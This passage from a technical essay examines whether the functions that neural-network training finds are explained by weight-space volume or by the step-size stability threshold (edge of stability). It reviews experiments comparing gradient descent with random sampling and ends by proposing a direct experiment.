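where γ is the step size and D measures how freely the weights diffuse. D depends on the learning coefficient and on a second quantity, the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly training spreads through the volume. The result is a tempered posterior that takes account of how accessible different solutions are. It answers part of the objection that SGD follows a path, because a solution can have a large volume and still be hard to reach.

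To test the theory, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They grouped the final weights into clusters and estimated the posterior with a separate sampling method. SGD favoured one cluster much more than the posterior did. After they adjusted the SGD distribution with their formula, it nearly matched the posterior, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where 0 is a perfect match. They chose the formula's adjustable length scale by comparing the theory with the SGD results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

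They also measured how far the weights move late in training. In ordinary diffusion, the distance grows as the square root of the number of steps, an exponent of 0.5. The exponent was 0.33 in a small language model and only 0.004 in a ResNet18, so training the ResNet for ten times as long would increase the distance by less than 1%. A network that hardly moves can't sample distant regions in proportion to their volume, so its earlier path must largely determine where it ends up, although a steady state inside one region could still describe it well.

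The derivation assumes large batches and a small step size, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker claim the correspondence only for reasonable choices of these settings. The stability threshold of 2/η could be treated as another limit on access, which would fit the spirit of the theory, but it would have to be added separately. Their measure of access comes from the learning coefficient and the spectral dimension, and the learning coefficient is the same for ½x² and 50x².

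### Adding the limit to the prior

The most direct repair is to include the stability condition in the sampling procedure. We draw weights from the prior and keep only those that fit the data and have a sharpness of at most 2/η. The resulting density is

P(w | D, η) ∝ p(w)·1[w fits D]·1[S(w) ≤ 2/η].

Restricting the prior to stable weight settings multiplies each function's original prior probability by the share of its weight settings that are stable, up to a constant. This rules out A at η = 0.04, but at η = 0.01 it again favours A by 25 to 1. In the model with two weights, it removes the 13% of the probability above the threshold at η = 0.5 and divides the rest by 0.87.

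The conditioned prior might explain why sharpness approaches the threshold. Suppose the volume of solutions with sharpness below s grows in proportion to s^k. If k is 50, about 99.5% of the volume with sharpness below 2/η lies within 10% of that limit. Progressive sharpening would then be a drift towards the region with the most volume. This is a serious possibility in high dimensions, where a small change in scale can change volume enormously. It could be tested by sampling random weights that fit the data, in proportion to their prior probability, and measuring how their sharpness is distributed.

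With this repair, the architecture, the data and the initialisation distribution are no longer enough to predict the solution. The extra condition comes from an analysis of gradient descent, and we would need a different one for Adam or momentum. It also applies to weights, so we can no longer work only with the probabilities of functions, because two functions with the same prior probability can have very different shares of stable weights.

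The conditioned prior also gives the same distribution for a given final step size, regardless of the earlier schedule. But in Andreyev and Beneventano's minibatch experiments, the final sharpness also depended on the earlier step size. A prior with a sharpness limit can't reproduce this unless we also condition it on the training path.

### Why the accounts often agree

Both accounts usually favour flatter minima. Shrinking every eigenvalue by the same factor increases the volume and makes the minimum stable over a wider range of step sizes. A minimum with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 1 does better than A on both criteria. We can expect the accounts to disagree mainly where one or a few directions are much sharper than the rest.

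Differences in volume can also be too large for the stability condition to reverse. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the probabilities of functions that fit the same data can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a factor of 25 is tiny by comparison. Suppose one function has prior probability 10⁻²⁰ and only 1% of its weight settings are stable, while another has probability 10⁻⁶⁰ and all its settings are stable. If we count only stable settings, the first function is still 10³⁸ times as probable as the second. The step size could then have a large effect on the weights without changing which function is most probable.

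This reply works only if the favoured functions have some stable parameter settings. In the one-hidden-layer networks that Mulayoff and colleagues analysed, a large enough step size excludes some functions completely, whatever their prior probability. Whether η changes which function training finds therefore depends on whether it removes a small part or nearly all of the favoured function's volume.

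### Variational learning has its own threshold

Variational learning methods make the volume around a solution part of the training objective. They train a distribution of weights instead of a single setting. Training minimises the average loss over this distribution and rewards it for being spread out, so it tends to favour regions where many nearby weights work well. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the step size also limits which solutions these methods reach.

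They first consider a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread and train only its mean. Each step draws N random settings from the distribution and averages their gradients. On the one-dimensional loss ½am², where m is the mean and σ² is the variance of the distribution, the update is

m → m − ηa(m + e),

where e is the average of the N random displacements and has variance σ²/N. The expected loss at the mean falls if

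a < (2/η) / (1 + σ²/(Nm²)).

The right-hand side is always below 2/η, and a wider distribution or fewer random samples per step lowers it further. For example, if σ = m and η = 0.01, the limit is 100 with one sample and 160 with four, and it approaches 200 as the number of samples grows. So the ordinary threshold on a quadratic would remain even with an exact average over the distribution.

On a quadratic, however, crossing this lower limit doesn't make the weights diverge. The added noise can stop the expected loss from falling, but the mean stays bounded as long as a is below 2/η. Neural networks behave differently because their curvature can change. Ghosh and colleagues trained fully connected networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that the sharpness settled close to the lower limit. Self-stabilization is a plausible reason, since random movement along a sharp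 direction can reduce the sharpness in the same way as regular oscillation. In these experiments, the variational networks also had higher test accuracy than those trained with gradient descent.

Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, study a version with no reward for spread and no penalty for departing from a prior. It minimises only the average loss, and it learns the spread as well as the mean. When the noise in the gradient is about as strong as the gradient itself, their theory gives a limit of roughly

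(2/η) / (1 + 1/M),

where M is the number of samples per step. In a small network, the measured sharpness followed this pattern, and fewer samples led to flatter minima. Minibatch noise vanishes once a network with squared error fits every example perfectly, but this sampling noise remains for as long as the distribution has any spread.

The objective in both methods is an average over a region of weight space, and the step size η does not appear in it. But η and the number of samples affect which region training reaches, because the optimiser moves in steps of finite size.

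## Experiments that compare random sampling with gradient descent

The probability that prior-weighted sampling gives a function does not depend on the step size η. If trained networks closely match sampled ones over a wide range of step sizes, η can't have much effect on which functions training finds, even if it changes the weights a lot. Several groups have compared trained and sampled networks, but none set out to study the edge of stability.

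### Guess-and-check

Guess-and-check draws random weights until a network fits the training data. The simplest way to compare it with gradient descent is to test how well the guessed networks classify new data. Scherlis and Belrose report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the networks Chiang and colleagues found this way generalised about as well as trained ones, at least on very simple tasks.

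*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this result to the architecture. Guess-and-check still worked when squared error replaced cross-entropy, but it failed when the ordinary network was replaced with an "unbiased learner", built without the usual preference for simple functions.

Random sampling is feasible only with very little data. If each randomly drawn network had an independent 50% chance of labeling each example correctly in a two-class problem, finding one that labels 32 examples correctly would take about 4 billion draws on average. Real networks require fewer draws, but the number still grows quickly with each extra example.

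Pakman and colleagues describe a study by Peleg and Hein (2024) that used at most 32 training examples. Networks found by guess-and-check did worse on new data than those trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein argued that the initialisation and the scaling of the loss could explain why Chiang and colleagues had found otherwise. Fan and colleagues cite the study as support for the volume hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess-and-check.

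### Counting functions

Two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so Mingard and colleagues compared the functions that networks learned, not just their accuracy. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a fixed test set, usually of 100 images. In their main experiment, the networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images with two classes, so two unrelated methods would almost never agree on all 100 labels by chance.

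The experiments estimated how often an optimiser finds each function by training the same architecture up to a million times from fresh random weights. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data at which the network classified every training image correctly, and its labels for the test images were then recorded.

Mingard and colleagues estimated the sampling probabilities using a theoretical result about very wide networks, because guess-and-check would have needed an infeasible number of draws to fit 10,000 images. As the width goes to infinity, the outputs of a random network follow a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. With squared error, one can condition this distribution on the training data exactly and draw functions from it. Cross-entropy requires a further approximation.

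One experiment on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units compared a million SGD runs at η = 0.01 with a million draws from the Gaussian process. In all, 913 functions appeared in both samples, accounting for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws. The two probabilities of a common function typically agreed within a factor of ten, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of the total under either method. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

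Mingard and colleagues also found correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, a small dataset about the ionosphere, and four other optimisers, including Adam and RMSprop. Some of the film-review evidence is weaker. In a test with relatively few samples, the shared functions made up 77% of the trained networks but only 54% of the draws. With cross-entropy, the estimated sampling probabilities had to be multiplied by about 115,000 to make them add up to 1, so that test provides little information about absolute probabilities.

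In a smaller experiment, Mingard and colleagues sampled weights directly instead of using the Gaussian process. The network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, small enough that they could draw 10 billion random weight settings and keep those that gave the right answer on 32 of the 128 possible inputs. The probabilities of functions were of similar size under SGD and under sampling. With cross-entropy, SGD consistently favoured the most likely functions, but only by about a factor of two.

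Mingard and colleagues conclude that, to a first approximation, volume determines the probability of a function. They also say that second-order differences depend on the batch size, the step size and the optimiser.

### Where the probabilities differ

One of their experiments varied the step size. They trained the MNIST network with Adam and cross-entropy, using three batch sizes, and then repeated the runs with the largest batch at four times the step size:

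| Batch size | Step size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

Quadrupling the step size lowered the average error by about half an image out of 100. It also brought the probabilities of the most common functions close to those at batch size 128. An account based on temperature predicts this, because the two settings have the same ratio of step size to batch size. The larger step size should also have lowered the stability threshold, so the close match is some evidence that the threshold has little effect on common functions. But for rarer functions, the match with batch size 128 was better when the step sizes were equal.

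This evidence is limited because Mingard and colleagues did not track sharpness. They also stopped each run as soon as it reached perfect training accuracy, which may have been before the threshold had much effect. The effect of batch size depended on the loss, and with squared error, larger batches gave a lower test error.

Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. SGD found every function they sampled from the kernel, but these functions accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the kernel samples may lack so many functions because the theory assumes infinitely small steps. If that is right, finite steps make a real difference to which functions training finds. But the theory also assumes infinite width, so the comparison doesn't isolate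 the effect of step size.

Training and sampling disagreed most when 20% of the training labels were randomised. Training still found nearly all the functions that were likely under sampling, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at one of them. The rest ended at functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process sample. The average test error was 13.4% after training and 5.8% under sampling.

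Mingard and colleagues attribute this to how unevenly probability is spread across functions. On clean data, a few functions are so much more likely than the rest that details of the optimiser can hardly change the outcome. Random labels make the probabilities more even, so other influences matter more. We should therefore expect the step size to affect the function most when labels are noisy. This fits Qiao and colleagues' result that a large enough step size prevents a network with one input variable from fitting every noisy label.

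### The effect of more training data

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why some tests support the volume hypothesis and others contradict it. Peleg and Hein had used tiny training sets. Yang and co-authors, who estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics, had used much larger ones and often found that typical solutions generalised at least as well as the best SGD runs. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

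They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so volume becomes a matter of counting. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, which rules out checking every setting, so they estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine) and calculate the new accuracies.
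2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1, using the current estimate of g.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair of accuracies by a factor greater than 1.

The third step makes the walk less likely to return to places it has visited often. Once the walk has visited all the accuracy pairs about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and starts a new round. The walk can reach perfect fits that random guessing would never find, and the final estimate shows how common each test accuracy is among those fits. The slowest case took 645 hours.

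Pakman and colleagues then compared the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the average accuracy of networks trained on the full batch. Gradient training did better in every case, by the following number of percentage points:

| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
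| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The advantage shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 examples, and in five of them between 300 and 600. The trend was less regular for minibatch training, whose advantage grew slightly in three of the six cases between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar trend. With 1,000 training images, only about 40% of the functions that Adagrad found were also in the Gaussian process sample, but the overlap was much larger with 5,000 or 10,000 images.

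The data support the trend but don't show that the gap closes. With 600 examples, full-batch training still led by 5 to 14 points. This advantage can't come from minibatch noise, but it could come from the gradient itself or from the finite step size. Pakman and colleagues used a single step size, so their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

### Volumes around trained networks

Other researchers estimate the volume around a trained network by measuring the distance to a boundary along random directions. Scherlis and Belrose mostly place this boundary where the network's outputs, rather than its loss, change by more than a small amount, and then average a suitable power of the distances. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated the chance of drawing a nearly equivalent network at random to be 1 in 10^360,000,000.

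Such volume estimates average the distance in each direction raised to the power of the number of weights, so the direction with the greatest distance determines almost the whole result. A random sample usually misses the longest directions, so the estimate is a lower bound that may be far too small. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling flat directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

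Comparing volumes between networks is more informative than looking at the absolute values. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to also do badly on a separate set of images. The second network ended with the smaller volume, although its volume had been larger for much of training. Fan and colleagues found that adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set noticeably reduced the volume.

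With image data, training reached solutions with more volume than the better solutions found using larger datasets. But Fan and colleagues report that training sometimes reached solutions with less volume than the alternatives when the task was to classify points on a spiral or do arithmetic modulo 97. They suggest that many small minima could together have a large volume, but measurements around individual minima can't confirm this.

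These measurements can also miss differences in sharpness that affect stability. For the product of two weights, Fan and colleagues calculate that their measure of volume is the same at every solution, from the flattest to the sharpest, but gradient descent can settle only at the flatter ones.

Scherlis and Belrose describe a calculation that separates volume from the effect of training. Let A and B be two regions of low-loss weights, let V be the prior probability of each region, and let ρ be the average factor by which training has changed the probability density there. Then

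log(P(A)/P(B)) = log(V_A/V_B) + log(ρ_A/ρ_B).

Before training, both values of ρ are 1, so only volume matters. The strong volume hypothesis requires the second term to stay at zero for regions with equal loss, which Scherlis and Belrose think is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker version, in which the volume term is still larger than the second term at the end of training. The step size η can have an effect only through ρ. Their experiments estimate V but not ρ, so they can't show how much η matters.

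### The best case for volume

The strongest form of the argument from these experiments requires only that the total probability of each function stay roughly the same, even if the weights are not distributed as the prior predicts. A lower limit on sharpness could rule out many weight settings without changing these totals, as long as it ruled out a similar share for every function.

Mingard and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. A few tens of functions out of 10³⁰ dominated both sampling and training. Changing the optimiser, batch size or step size changed the probabilities of these functions, but the same functions still dominated. An effect of half an image out of 100 may matter in practice, but it explains little about why networks generalise at all.

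Close agreement between training and sampling at several step sizes would limit how much η can affect which functions training finds. Suppose that, for every set of functions, the probability that training finds a member of the set is within 3 percentage points of the set's probability under sampling, at both η = 0.01 and η = 0.04. Then the probability that training finds a member of any given set differs by at most 6 percentage points between the two step sizes.

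The published agreement is much looser. If probabilities match only within a factor of ten, a function with a probability of 4% under sampling could have a probability of 2% at one step size and 10% at another. Labels on 100 images also describe a function only coarsely. When Mulayoff and colleagues increased the step size, they obtained a smoother function. The difference was in its numerical outputs, which can vary between networks that give the same labels.

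The tests may also not have probed the edge of stability. Mingard and colleagues trained on minibatches and stopped at perfect accuracy. The weights in the networks that Pakman and colleagues sampled can only be −1 or 1, so they cannot make small oscillations. The Gaussian process gives functions without weights, so one cannot calculate a sample's sharpness and check whether it is below 2/η. The experiments are good evidence that volume matters, but they do not establish how much the threshold changes the result.

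### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep the data, architecture and initialisation distribution fixed, and change only the step size. The seven-input network that Mingard and colleagues used is a good place to start because it has only about 2,000 weights, so researchers could sample it directly and calculate the sharpness of every sample.

They would train it with plain full-batch gradient descent and squared error, starting from the same large set of random weights at each step size. A pilot run with very small steps would give λ_max, the highest sharpness along the gradient flow path from each starting point. They should then choose step sizes η that put 2/η well above the typical λ_max in some runs and well below it in others. The sharpness might hardly rise with only 32 training examples, and the experiment would then need a harder task. All runs should stop at the same low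 loss, and the researchers should report how many diverged at each step size, since the remaining runs may not be typical.

The next step is to compare three distributions over functions:

- **Trained:** the functions that gradient descent reaches at step size η.
- **Sampled:** the functions of random networks that fit the training data.
- **Restricted:** the functions of those sampled networks whose sharpness is at most 2/η.

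The sampled networks need a low squared error as well as correct labels, because the stability condition applies near a minimum. Random draws may be too inefficient at finding such networks, so the researchers might need a guided walk like that of Pakman and colleagues, adapted to continuous weights. A smooth activation function would avoid the kinks of ReLU, which complicate the meaning of sharpness.

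For example, suppose only two functions, f and g, fit the data, with probabilities of 75% and 25% under sampling. Suppose also that at η = 0.04, 20% of the sampled settings for f are stable and 90% of those for g are. The restricted distribution then gives f a probability of 40% and g 60%. Finally, suppose training finds f in 78% of runs when η is too small to reach the edge.

If training still finds f in about 78% of runs at η = 0.04, the threshold has at most changed which weights training reaches, and the volume account is right about the functions. If the share of f falls to about 40%, restricting the volume account to stable weights is enough to correct it. If the share is 60% or 95%, the path of training matters in a way that neither sampled distribution captures.

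The comparison has to focus on how the results change with η, because gradient descent may differ from sampling even with very small steps, as it does by 3 points here. With 10,000 runs at each step size, a change of 2 points in the share of f would be more than three times its standard error. This many runs is feasible, since Mingard and colleagues trained up to a million copies of a much larger network. The researchers should also record the numerical outputs on all 128 inputs, since a larger step size could change these without changing any labels.
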